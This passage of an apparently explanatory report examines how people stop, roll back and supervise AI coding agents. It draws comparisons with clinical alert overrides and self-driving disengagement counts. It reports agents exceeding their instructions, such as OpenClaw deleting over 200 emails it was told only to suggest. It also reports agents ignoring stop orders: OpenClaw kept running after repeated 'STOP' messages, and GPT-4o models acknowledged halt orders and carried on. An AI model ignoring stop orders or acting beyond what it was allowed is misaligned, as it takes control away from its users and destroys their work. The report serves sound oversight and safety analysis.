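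In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and control through messaging apps. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), the agent deleted more than 200 emails from her inbox.

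Yue said her inbox was so large that the software had to compress the conversation to make room, and that this lost her instruction. Willison (2026), who writes a blog about AI software, reproduced her posts and described her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 PM she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with a note to "keep looping until we clear everything old". She finally ran to the computer to stop it.

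At the time, OpenClaw had a stop that didn't depend on the model. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to the program's code, shows that in the earlier version this stop worked only when the entire message was one of six words, such as "stop" or "abort". None of Yue's messages met that condition, so if she was running that version, the software treated them all as ordinary text for the model.

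The change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" to the list. OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026) places it in version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Willison's post. The changelog doesn't mention Yue, but the match with her wording suggests that her case prompted the change. "Do not do that" still didn't work after the change, but OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists that phrase too.

The story comes from Yue's own posts. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026) raised the possibility that none of it was real, partly because she never tried the word "stop" by itself. The old code makes her account more plausible because it explains why the agent would have ignored what she did type.

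Yue's delay was very different from the one in the worked example. She noticed the problem and reacted while the agent was still deleting, but the fourth stage failed for at least two minutes. A longer list of stop phrases makes that failure less likely, but it can't cover everything a frightened person might type. Matching any message that contains "stop" would end runs by mistake, for example when someone types "stop using tabs". A button avoids both problems. OpenClaw still advises users to end a background process by asking the agent to kill it, which means that kind of stop depends on the model.

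*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) compared stops enforced by software with stops left to the model. Agents based on six models worked on a small task, and an order to halt appeared in the output of one of their tools. In half of the 240 runs with a halt order, software watched for the order and ended the agent's loop. This worked in all 120 runs, but the design guaranteed that result, so it mainly shows that the code had no bugs. In the other half, the models had to decide whether to stop, and they did so in 28 of 120 runs. One model stopped every time, while each of the other five stopped in at most 5 of 20 runs.

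In another of Munirathinam's experiments, the order to stop arrived as a message in the conversation, which is closer to a user typing "stop". GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini acknowledged the order in all 20 runs but never stopped. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the task, and often mentioned the halt only afterwards. Both models were already old in 2026, and newer ones may obey more reliably. The difference between models is a reason not to rely on obedience, because a company could lose the ability to stop its agent just by switching models.

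Agents have similar trouble with milder corrections. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web agents built on six models by adding to, revising or withdrawing the user's request partway through a task. The agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions. So even when a correction reaches the model promptly, the agent may still do some of the old task.

### Thirty incidents

Yan's study is the most detailed account of what happens when people try to regain control of coding agents. It reconstructs 30 incidents from public reports about Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

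| When the user noticed | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Before the action began | 0 |
| During the action | 9 |
| Afterwards, before further effects | 5 |
| Only after damage had occurred | 16 |

Interventions fully contained the problem in 6 incidents, partly contained it in 8, and failed in 8. The user didn't try to intervene in 5 incidents, and the result is unknown in 3.

These counts aren't rates, because Yan chose the incidents deliberately. A script ranked 1,161 reports by how relevant they seemed to control and its failure, and Yan read those near the top. Yan included only incidents in which an action or a change in the agent's controls had real consequences. An error that someone spotted and refused at a permission prompt would almost never qualify, so the zero in the first row mostly reflects the selection rule. The rule also specifically admitted cases in which a stop or a recovery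 had failed, which raises the share of failures. One person did all the coding, and several incidents came from the same defect.

The study is more useful for showing how stops fail. A Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits that nobody had asked for. The agent stopped editing, but then ran a command to reverse its changes without checking whether the user had unsaved work. In another case, a Codex user stopped a stalled process, and the next message started it again.

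A log would count both of these as interventions, and a chart of intervention rates would not show that they had gone wrong. Yan proposes that agents confirm a stop with a lasting change of state and distinguish completed actions from cancelled ones. Users would then know what to repair, and an analyst could count how many actions the agent completed before each stop took effect.

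## Checkpoints and undo in place of stopping the agent

A user who can easily undo an agent's mistakes has less reason to stop it. Many coding agents now save checkpoints, so the user can let a turn finish, look at the result and go back if it is wrong. Users may then roll back a mistake that they would once have interrupted the agent to correct.

### What a checkpoint saves

Claude Code creates a checkpoint each time the user sends a prompt, and it backs up files before its editing tools change them. To go back, the user presses Escape twice or types `/rewind`, then picks an earlier prompt from a list. According to Anthropic, the user can restore the code, the conversation or both. Restoring the code returns edited files to their earlier contents and deletes files the agent created.

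Suppose the agent has rewritten auth.ts badly. If the programmer restores only the code, the model still has the discussion in its context and can try another fix, but the discussion describes edits that no longer exist. If she restores both the code and the conversation, the context matches the files again, but the model has no record of what failed and may repeat it. If she restores only the conversation, the bad edit stays in the file, so this shouldn't count as a rollback of the agent's work in a log.

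Claude Code's backups cover only changes made with its editing tools, so rewinding doesn't restore a file the agent deleted with a shell command. According to Cline's *Checkpoints*, Cline saves the project's files after every tool call, including shell commands, in a second Git repository separate from the project's own history. This captures changes made by any program, but it can take up a lot of storage and slow the agent down in a large project.

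Cursor's documentation describes other designs, as do Kiro's *Checkpoints and rewind*, Google's *Checkpointing* for Gemini CLI, Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, and Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* for Hermes Agent.

| Tool | When it saves | What a restore can bring back | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git | When someone commits | Committed files | Uncommitted work, ignored files, files outside the project |
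| Claude Code | At each user prompt | Files, conversation or both | Shell commands, most subagents' edits, linked files |
| Cursor | At each prompt that leads to code changes | Files | The user's own edits |
| Kiro | At each user prompt | Files and conversation | Shell commands, changes by add-on tools |
| Gemini CLI | Before an approved file edit | Files and conversation, with the edit offered again | Files outside the project |
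| Cline | After each tool call | Files, conversation or both | Files outside the project |
| Hermes Agent | Before file edits and destructive commands, at most once per folder per turn | Files and the last turn of conversation | Files over 10 MB, work inside containers |
| Replit | At milestones in the work | Files, conversation and, if selected, the development database | The production database |

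A restore can also destroy the user's own work. In Kiro, if the user edits a file by hand after the agent has changed it, restoring the checkpoint discards the hand edit. Hermes Agent avoids this by comparing each file with the version the agent last wrote and skipping any that differ, unless the user asks for a full restore.

When a user restores an earlier version of the code, Replit leaves the database unchanged by default, so the restored code may not work with the current database.

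### Effects outside the project

None of these restores can recall an email or a payment. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the outside world, which software can restore only in part. A second action can make up for some actions, as a refund does for a payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying actions by whether such compensation exists, and requiring explicit authorization where it doesn't.

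Restoring a conversation can cause a new error. If the agent pays an invoice and the user then restores the conversation to an earlier point, the payment stands but the model's context no longer includes it, so the agent may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several systems that guard against this by recording which effects have already reached the outside world. One of them, ACRFence, works only if someone has identified those effects as irreversible.

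Such protection is uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, reports that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that the ability to undo external effects was even rarer.

### What 290 reports of damaged files suggest

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing access to files. Of these, 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, and the other 83 described weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. Where the researchers could tell whether the user could recover, 31% of cases were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort and 40% were unrecoverable. People are more likely to report a lost drive than a file they quickly restored, so the 40% is weak evidence of how often ordinary mistakes are permanent.

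The reports are better evidence about where recovery fails. In 42% of the cases with a known location, the harm reached beyond the project, where Git and most checkpoints don't record changes. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete. Some filesystems can save snapshots, but restoring a whole filesystem may discard the user's unrelated work along with the agent's.

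Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS to close these gaps. It holds the agent's changes in a separate area and leaves the real files untouched until the user accepts the changes. The agent sees the files as if its changes had already been applied. After each command, the system takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can return to an earlier snapshot by itself. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS can ask the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

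The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, it accepted the changes as normal, including the deletion of a source folder. The user would have had to catch those changes in the final review. The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, so the agent and user would have more to check in a real project.

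YoloFS also reduced interruptions by the agent. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed the user's input 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about as often. But YoloFS protects only files, so an agent using it could still send the wrong email.

### When it pays to watch

Suppose watching a run takes the user 10 minutes. If there is a 10% chance of an error that takes 30 minutes to fix by undoing and redoing the work, not watching loses the user 3 minutes on average, so letting the agent run saves time. If there is instead a 3% chance of irreversible harm as bad as losing 500 minutes, the average loss from not watching is equivalent to 15 minutes, so it is better to watch or require approval.

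Watching is worthwhile when

*time spent watching < chance of an error × cost of the error if nobody watches*

Watching for 10 minutes breaks even when the chance of the 30-minute error is 33%, or when the chance of the 500-minute harm is 2%. A small risk can therefore justify close supervision if the user can't undo the result.

Many runs carry both risks. If only one step is irreversible and checking it takes 2 minutes, the user has three options:

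| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Let everything run | 3 + 15 = 18 minutes |
| Watch everything | 10 minutes |
| Approve the irreversible step and let the rest run | 2 + 3 = 5 minutes |

These figures hold only if a person who checks always catches the problem early enough and can then fix it without losing any time. If someone watching for the irreversible harm would catch it only 60% of the time, watching prevents 9 minutes of expected loss instead of 15, so it is no longer worth the 10 minutes it takes.

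In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people adjust how closely they check an action based on its consequences, trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They recommend that tools make it clearer whether an action is reversible, since users can't weigh its consequences without knowing.

### Counting interruptions and rollbacks together

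Suppose the invented company introduces checkpoints at the start of the third quarter, and users again run 4,000 turns:

| Turns in which the user | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Only interrupted | 280 | 120 |
| Interrupted and rolled back | 40 | 60 |
| Only rolled back | 20 | 160 |
| Did either | 340 | 340 |

Interruptions fell by 44%, from 320 to 180, while rollbacks rose from 60 to 220. Users stepped in on 8.5% of turns in both quarters, so they may have replaced one kind of intervention with another. Someone who looked only at interruptions would see what appears to be a large improvement.

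Adding interruptions to rollbacks counts turns with both twice, giving totals of 380 and then 400. A better report would give interruptions per agent-hour, rollbacks per turn that changed something, and the share of turns with either. A steady share doesn't prove that rollbacks replaced interruptions, because the agent could have made more errors while users noticed fewer. Giving checkpoints to a randomly chosen half of users would be a stronger test.

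Rollbacks also need a counting rule. A user who returns to a checkpoint from three prompts ago discards three turns at once. The company can count this as one rollback, assign it to the earliest discarded turn, and record how many turns and tool calls the user discarded. With Cline, the same user might step back through several checkpoints one at a time, so restores with no new message between them should count as one rollback.

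The log should also record who started the restore, because no user has intervened when an agent reverses its own mistake, as in the YoloFS tests. A typed "undo that" still counts as pushback, so a more convenient restore button could lower pushback as well as interruptions. If the user rejects changes that YoloFS is still holding, the company should count that as a rollback, even though the real files never changed.

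### Errors and experiments

Some rollbacks end an experiment that went as planned. A programmer might ask for two designs of a login page, look at both and restore the first. In a log, that restore would look the same as one made because the agent had broken the page.

Kiro has a separate "fork" command, which starts a new conversation from an earlier turn and leaves the files unchanged. Someone who forks is more likely to be trying an alternative than undoing damage. Replit lets users move forward again after a rollback, and switching back and forth suggests that they are comparing versions. Neither behavior proves that the user is experimenting, because a user may also fork after a misunderstanding or move forward after rolling back too far.

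A labeller can use the messages around the restore:

- If the user said beforehand that this was a trial, or asked for alternatives, and then chose between working versions, label it an experiment.
- If the user reported a failure, or resent the request with a correction, classify the reason using the codebook, since the fault may lie in the request.
- If the user restored the files and said nothing relevant, label it "cannot tell".

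Even when a programmer rolls back an experiment, the cause can be an error by the agent. Suppose the programmer asks the agent to try a new login library, then rolls back the change because the agent's code crashes. The agent caused that rollback, even though the programmer had called the change a trial. If she rolls it back because the library is too slow, the agent isn't at fault.

The company could also ask users why they are restoring a checkpoint when they do it, with choices such as "something was wrong" and "trying another approach". Asking in only a random sample of restores would keep people from clicking through the question out of habit. If 90 of the 220 third-quarter rollbacks followed errors, 70 ended experiments and 60 were unclear, the company should report that between 90 and 150 followed errors.

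### How often people roll back

Very little has been published on how often people roll back an agent's work, and none of the large studies of coding agents gives a rate per turn or per session. Nous Research says that "most users never use /rollback", which is one reason it turned checkpoints off by default, but it gives no figure. Its users may also undo work with Git, which wouldn't count as using /rollback. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), about a coding agent called OpenDev, reports that users rarely need to undo anything older than the last dozen or so file operations, but it gives no data either.

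Default settings will affect any future figures on rollbacks. Checkpoints are on by default in Cline and off in Gemini CLI, so a lower rollback rate in Gemini CLI could mean only that fewer users have checkpoints turned on.

The research datasets offer indirect evidence about rollbacks. In the data of Baumann and colleagues, users deleted about 30% of the lines that agents wrote, but that figure combines lines removed by restoring files with lines removed by hand. The paper also gives no separate rate for rejections, the kind of pushback closest to a rollback.

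Tang and colleagues count it as a takeover when a developer reports reverting the agent's work, so their takeovers include some rollbacks. Takeovers were most common, at 13.33%, when the agent had done more than the developer asked. The researchers suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than describing which extra changes to remove.

### Does easy undo make people careless?

Cline's documentation presents checkpoints as an alternative to "carefully reviewing every change before approving". One objection is that people who expect to undo mistakes will stop looking for them.

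Watching less can still be sensible. In the first example above, a user who watches every run spends 10 minutes to avoid an average loss of 3 minutes. Reviewing the finished work may also be easier than judging each step as it happens, because the user can run the tests and see all the changes together.

But this reply assumes that the user notices the error afterwards. Suppose the user finds only half of the errors when the run ends, and each of the others costs 300 minutes later. The average cost of not watching is then

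*10% × (½ × 30 + ½ × 300) = 16.5 minutes*

Watching for 10 minutes would now take less time overall if it caught those errors. In the reports Zhong and colleagues collected, 83% of users whose awareness of the harm was known noticed it immediately. That figure is probably too high for mistakes in general, since people can't report harm they never notice.

Delay also makes undoing harder. Restoring an old checkpoint discards the good work done since, and the checkpoint may already have been deleted. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for a session's 100 most recent checkpoints and normally deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Hermes Agent keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project by default and deletes the checkpoints of projects untouched for a week. A team that relies on undo should therefore schedule its review before the checkpoints expire. It should also test a restore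 on the kinds of changes its agents make.

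## What clinicians' alert overrides and test drivers' takeovers show

Hospitals and self-driving car companies tracked how people responded to automated systems years before anyone supervised a coding agent. The hospital research is especially useful because experts reviewed patients' records to check whether doctors were right to ignore a warning. The car data show what can go wrong when an intervention count becomes a public score.

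### Overriding an alert is like approving an action

When a doctor prescribes a drug on a computer, decision-support software compares the order with the patient's record. It may warn that the drug interacts with another one, that the patient is allergic to it, or that the dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys. The doctor can accept the alert by changing or cancelling the order, or *override* it and go ahead.

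A doctor who overrides an alert dismisses the warning and lets the action proceed, so the closest match in an agent session is approving a permission prompt. Accepting the alert is more like refusing the prompt, because it stops the action. A 90% override rate therefore corresponds to a 10% refusal rate, not to a user interrupting 90% of turns.

Clinical alerts are only partly comparable to agents' permission prompts. A doctor who gets an alert wrote the order and usually knows the patient, while an agent's user is judging an action that a model proposed. An alert also warns of a specific danger, whereas most permission prompts appear because of the type of action, whether or not anything is wrong with it. So users who approve more than 90% of an agent's prompts aren't necessarily less careful than doctors who override 90% of alerts.

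### How often prescribers override alerts

In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that prescribers overrode between 49% and 96% of most kinds of drug safety alert. The exception was warnings of serious overdoses, of which they overrode about a quarter.

The range has hardly changed since. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found override rates from 46% to 96% across 23 studies. Two newer reviews cover only alerts about drug interactions. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) gives an average of 90%, while O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, calculated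 79.8%. Neither average is a reliable estimate for a particular hospital. In the 2024 review, almost all the variation between the 16 studies came from real differences between them rather than chance.

The rate also depends on the counting rule. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* counts an identical order within 48 hours as an override, because many physicians who had apparently accepted an alert then entered the same order again. An agent's user can do much the same by refusing a command and approving an identical one a minute later. Counting only the first answer would overstate how often the user stopped the agent.

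Van der Sijs and colleagues mention a proposal to cap the override rate at 40%, which came with no explanation for the figure. It is hard to see how anyone could choose a cap without knowing how many alerts should be overridden. In two of the studies in their review, more than a third of the alerts were false alarms.

### The same rate with good and bad judgement

One study that Poly and colleagues include covered outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011. Experts compared a sample of 600 overrides with the patients' records and judged whether each was appropriate. Prescribers had overridden three of the alert types at almost the same rate:

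| Subject of the alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48 |
| Patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |

The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that the experts judged inappropriate. Prescribers were usually right to dismiss an allergy alert, often because the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction, but they were usually wrong to dismiss a kidney alert. This difference does not appear in the override rates.

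A larger study supports the result for allergies. AHRQ PSNet (2019), a US government website on patient safety, summarizes an analysis of more than 150,000 allergy warnings. Clinicians overrode about four in five, and reviewers judged more than 96% of those overrides appropriate.

Experts' verdicts also need checking. In the same outpatient study, prescribers overrode 60% of interaction alerts, and the experts judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* describes another review of interaction alerts from the same three years, in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Prescribers there also overrode 60% of the alerts, but reviewers judged 68% of the overrides appropriate.

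The two studies may well have examined mostly the same alerts, since one had 24,849 interaction alerts and the other about 24,900. Different samples could explain some of the gap, but the study with the more favorable verdict was the one that chose the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. It is more likely that the reviewers used different criteria. Reviewers within each study agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89 in the first and 0.84 in the second, but this shows only that they applied their rules consistently. Another team might have chosen different rules. Anyone who has experts judge an agent user's approvals should therefore publish the criteria and keep them fixed from one quarter to the next.

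Doctors often give "will monitor" as their reason for overriding an alert, which is a good reason only if they then monitor the patient. Similarly, a user who approves an agent's risky command because they plan to check the result later has a good reason only if they do check it.

Judgements of whether an override was appropriate do have some connection to harm. In an intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues also include, two pharmacists judged 82% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. When the patient then received the drug, possible or definite harm followed 16.5% of the inappropriate overrides and 2.7% of the appropriate ones. The reviewers who assessed harm didn't know the pharmacists' judgements. But because appropriate overrides were much more common, these rates imply that they preceded about 43 of the 56 cases of harm. In 52 of the 56, the drug was only a possible cause. A reasonable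 decision can still end badly, so neither a count of bad outcomes nor a review of the decisions can replace the other.

Accepting an alert can also be a mistake. Van der Sijs and colleagues point out that cancelling an order because of an alert may deprive a patient of the right drug. A user who refuses an agent's correct edit makes the same kind of mistake, so a rising refusal rate could mean more of these errors rather than better supervision.

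### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often

*Alert fatigue* is the usual explanation for high override rates. Van der Sijs and colleagues describe it as a mental state in which too many alerts have used up a person's time and energy, so they ignore important alerts as well as unimportant ones. In one survey in their review, 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding drug interaction alerts without checking them.

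Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two possible causes of alert fatigue. One is *cognitive overload*, in which people receive too much information to pick out what matters. The other is *desensitization*, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have seen it. The remedy for overload is fewer uninformative alerts, while the remedy for desensitization might be to change how an old alert looks.

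The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, covering about 1.3 million reminders (to offer a vaccine, for example) and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. In the raw figures, clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 15.8% of them, and the others accepted 26.7%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats, meaning the same reminder about the same patient in the same year.

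The number of patients clinicians saw in a year made no detectable difference to how likely they were to accept a reminder. Time pressure could still matter, because a yearly total doesn't show whether a doctor was running late when a reminder appeared.

To test for desensitization, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a flu vaccination reminder. The researchers suspect that patients who came late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitization in general, and the paper cites an experiment in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

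The results support the overload explanation, but the study was observational. Clinicians who got more reminders per visit may have had sicker patients, for whom more of the reminders were unsuitable, though the analysis adjusted for the number of illnesses. The researchers also couldn't check whether each override was appropriate. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Ignoring a repeat may be sensible if the clinician has already considered the question.

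For agents, this suggests reporting a user's tenth approval of the same test command separately from the first. A standing rule could remove many of these repeats without hiding anything the user hadn't already considered. The drug alerts are less useful here because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the acceptance rate could hardly fall further.

Doctors may override useless alerts from the first day, so a high override rate doesn't measure fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated how to measure fatigue. That review used the number of alerts, which is a possible cause of fatigue. Ray and colleagues argue that tired doctors would override different types of alert at similar rates. If the rates differ, as they did in the outpatient study, the doctors may instead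 be misjudging one type of alert. Making the danger it warns of clearer could then help more than showing the alert less often.

They propose looking for a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other causes. Nobody has validated this measure yet, and it needs care when important alerts are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 alerts should lead to a changed order. At first, doctors change 80 of those orders and override everything else, and a year later they change only 40:

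| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 92% | 96% |
| Appropriate responses to all alerts | 98% | 94% |
| Appropriate responses to the 100 important alerts | 80% | 40% |

Attention to the important alerts has halved, but both overall figures have moved by only four points. A company looking for fatigue among its agents' users would have the same problem with permission prompts, and would need to know which prompts mattered.

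### What happened when hospitals removed alerts

Removing irrelevant alerts can lower the override rate even if clinicians pay no more attention to the alerts that remain. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired such alerts. The removal alone could explain the drop. Suppose that the pharmacists override 930 of 1,000 alerts. If the hospital removes 500 that they always overrode, they will override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, without changing any decisions.

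The same arithmetic applies to agents. If users refuse 30 of 1,000 permission prompts and a new version stops asking about 500 harmless actions, the refusal rate rises from 3% to 6%. To find out whether people now pay more attention, the company must compare the two versions' refusal rates on the kinds of prompt that appear in both.

The best evidence that fewer alerts can help comes from a randomized trial of 9,887 patients in nine Dutch intensive care units, described in Medical Xpress' *Study shows a computerized decision support system reduces high-risk drug combinations* (2024). A panel of doctors and pharmacists chose which drug interactions were dangerous enough in intensive care to warrant an alert, and the software showed only those alerts. Each unit switched to the new system at a random time, so the researchers could compare the periods before and after the switch.

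Patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations under the new system, after adjustment for differences between patients and units. When doctors did use such a combination, they monitored the patient better, and stays in intensive care became shorter. These results are more convincing than a lower override rate because they concern what happened to patients. But four of the nine units had no interaction alerts until the trial introduced them, so the 12% doesn't measure the effect of removing alerts alone.

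Other hospitals have kept their alerts but sorted them into tiers by severity. This can direct prescribers' attention to the most serious alerts, but evidently only if they trust the labels. In one of the studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, prescribers overrode 27% of high-level overdose alerts and 53% of low-level ones, but in another they overrode 89% of high-level interaction alerts and 85% of low-level ones.

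Choosing which alerts to remove is also difficult. Van der Sijs and colleagues, in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, found that switching alerts off for a whole hospital was problematic because doctors differed in their knowledge of drugs, and departments differed in how routinely they monitored patients. A junior doctor may learn something from an alert that a specialist always ignores. Similarly, a beginner may need an explanation of a command that an experienced programmer can approve safely, so frequent approval by heavy users is a weak reason to remove a prompt for everyone.

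It is less clear whether interaction alerts protect patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies, covering 43,413 patients, that compared care with and without these alerts. The alerts changed prescribing modestly but didn't significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The results are compatible with anything from a 44% reduction in the odds of harm to a 34% increase. Even so, they are a reason not to judge a safety prompt by how often people obey it.

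### Miles per disengagement

A test driver in a self-driving car is more like someone watching an agent. The car drives, and the driver takes the wheel if something goes wrong, which is both an interruption and a takeover.

For years, California required companies with a permit to test automated cars to report their *disengagements* annually. A disengagement was a switch out of automated driving because the system had detected a failure or because safety required the driver to take control immediately. Companies also had to report how many miles their cars had driven in automated mode. Little else about the cars' performance was public, and journalists ranked companies by miles per disengagement.

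The definition left companies to judge which takeovers to count. Suppose a car drives 10,000 miles, during which the driver takes control 10 times to end a planned test, 20 times as a precaution and 10 times to correct a dangerous mistake. Counting all 40 gives 250 miles per disengagement. Leaving out the planned endings gives 333, and counting only the dangerous mistakes gives 1,000. The rule excluded planned endings, but a company still had to decide which precautions safety had required. It might replay the scene in a simulator to see what the car would have done, but then the result also depends on how realistic the simulator is.

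The route can affect the rate even more. If the same car needs help once every 5,000 miles on motorways and once every 500 miles in a city, a company that does 90% of its testing on motorways will average about 2,600 miles per disengagement. A company that does 90% in the city will average about 550. The second company's average will be almost five times worse, even though it may learn more from its testing.

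The instructions a company gives its test drivers also affect its disengagement rate. A cautious company tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, so it reports more disengagements than one whose drivers wait to see whether the car recovers. Ranking companies by this rate therefore rewards waiting, even though waiting makes the test more dangerous.

Small counts make the rankings even less reliable. A company with 6 disengagements in 100,000 miles averages about 16,700 miles per disengagement, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 7,700 to 45,000 miles.

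California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on April 28, 2026. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless testing in 2018. According to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, companies must report system failures, hard braking and immobilized vehicles, in addition to collisions. A sensor can record hard braking whether or not a person is in the car, but there are no takeovers to record once the company removes the driver, just as there are no refusals to record once auto-approve removes the prompts.

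The rules also require a minimum test mileage. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to deploy them. Heavy vehicles must complete 500,000 miles in each phase. Distance alone is limited evidence of safety, because 50,000 miles without a serious failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about one per 17,000 miles. The new framework also covers *safety cases*, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

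Agent companies face the same problems with definitions and incentives, and their tasks vary in difficulty as test routes do. A team told to raise its number of tool calls per interruption could do so without improving the agent, by giving it easier tasks or discouraging users from stepping in. Companies could follow California's example and also report events that don't depend on a user's reaction, such as tests that fail after the agent has declared a task finished.

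The car figures are less useful for estimating how many agent errors people catch. A company pays a test driver to watch the road continuously, and the driver can see at once when the car drifts out of its lane. An agent's user may be in a meeting while it works, and a mistake in its code may go unnoticed until a customer finds it. Users therefore probably miss a larger share of serious errors than test drivers did.

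## Working out why an intervention rate fell

A simple formula separates the possible reasons for a fall in an intervention rate:

*r = e × d × a + b*

Here *r* is the share of turns with an intervention, and the other letters mean:

- *e*: the share of turns with an error that matters
- *d*: the chance that the user notices such an error
- *a*: the chance that a user who notices it then intervenes in the way the log counts
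- *b*: the share of turns with an intervention unrelated to any error, such as stopping an agent that has done enough

The formula assumes at most one error and one intervention per turn. If *e* is 0.20, *d* is 0.50, *a* is 0.80 and *b* is 0.02, the rate is 0.08 + 0.02, or 10%. Halving any of the first three lowers it to 6%:

| Change | Rate | Errors per 100 turns | Noticed but let pass | Not noticed |
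|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Agents make half as many errors | 6% | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Users notice half as many | 6% | 20 | 1 | 15 |
| Users act on half as many | 6% | 20 | 6 | 10 |

A company that knows only its rate can't tell which of these changes happened. Two factors can also move in opposite directions. If errors rose to 30 per 100 turns and users noticed one in six instead of one in two, the rate would again be 6%, but 25 errors per 100 turns would go unnoticed.

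In these examples, interventions over errors fall by half, from 8 to 4 per 100 turns, but the overall rate falls by only 40% because *b*, the rate of interventions unrelated to errors, stays the same. Those unrelated interventions make up a fifth of the original total, which is realistic, since at least 19% of the interruptions that Anthropic classified had reasons other than agent errors.

Rearranging the formula gives the number that matters most:

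*share of turns with an unnoticed error = e − (r − b) ÷ a*

To use it, a company needs an estimate of *e* that doesn't depend on users' reactions, for example from experts who check a random sample of turns.

### Where each explanation fits

More reliable agents lower *e*. Users who check less lower *d*, whether they have learned where they can trust the agent or have stopped paying attention, but these two groups drop different checks.

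Suppose that 10 of the 20 errors take 5 minutes each to fix later, the other 10 take an hour each, and users notice half of each kind. If users stop catching the 5-minute errors, they lose an extra 25 minutes per 100 turns, compared with an extra 300 minutes if they stop catching the one-hour errors. In both cases the intervention rate is 6% and 15 errors go unnoticed. If the dropped checks used to take an hour, dropping them was sensible in the first case and a mistake in the second.

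Users can also stop checking turns where errors are rare, but this can't lower the rate much. Suppose 60 of the 100 turns are routine and contain only 3 of the 20 errors. If users stop checking those turns altogether, the rate falls from 10% to 8.8%. A fall to 6% would mean that they were also missing errors, or letting them pass, in the other 40 turns, where most errors occur.

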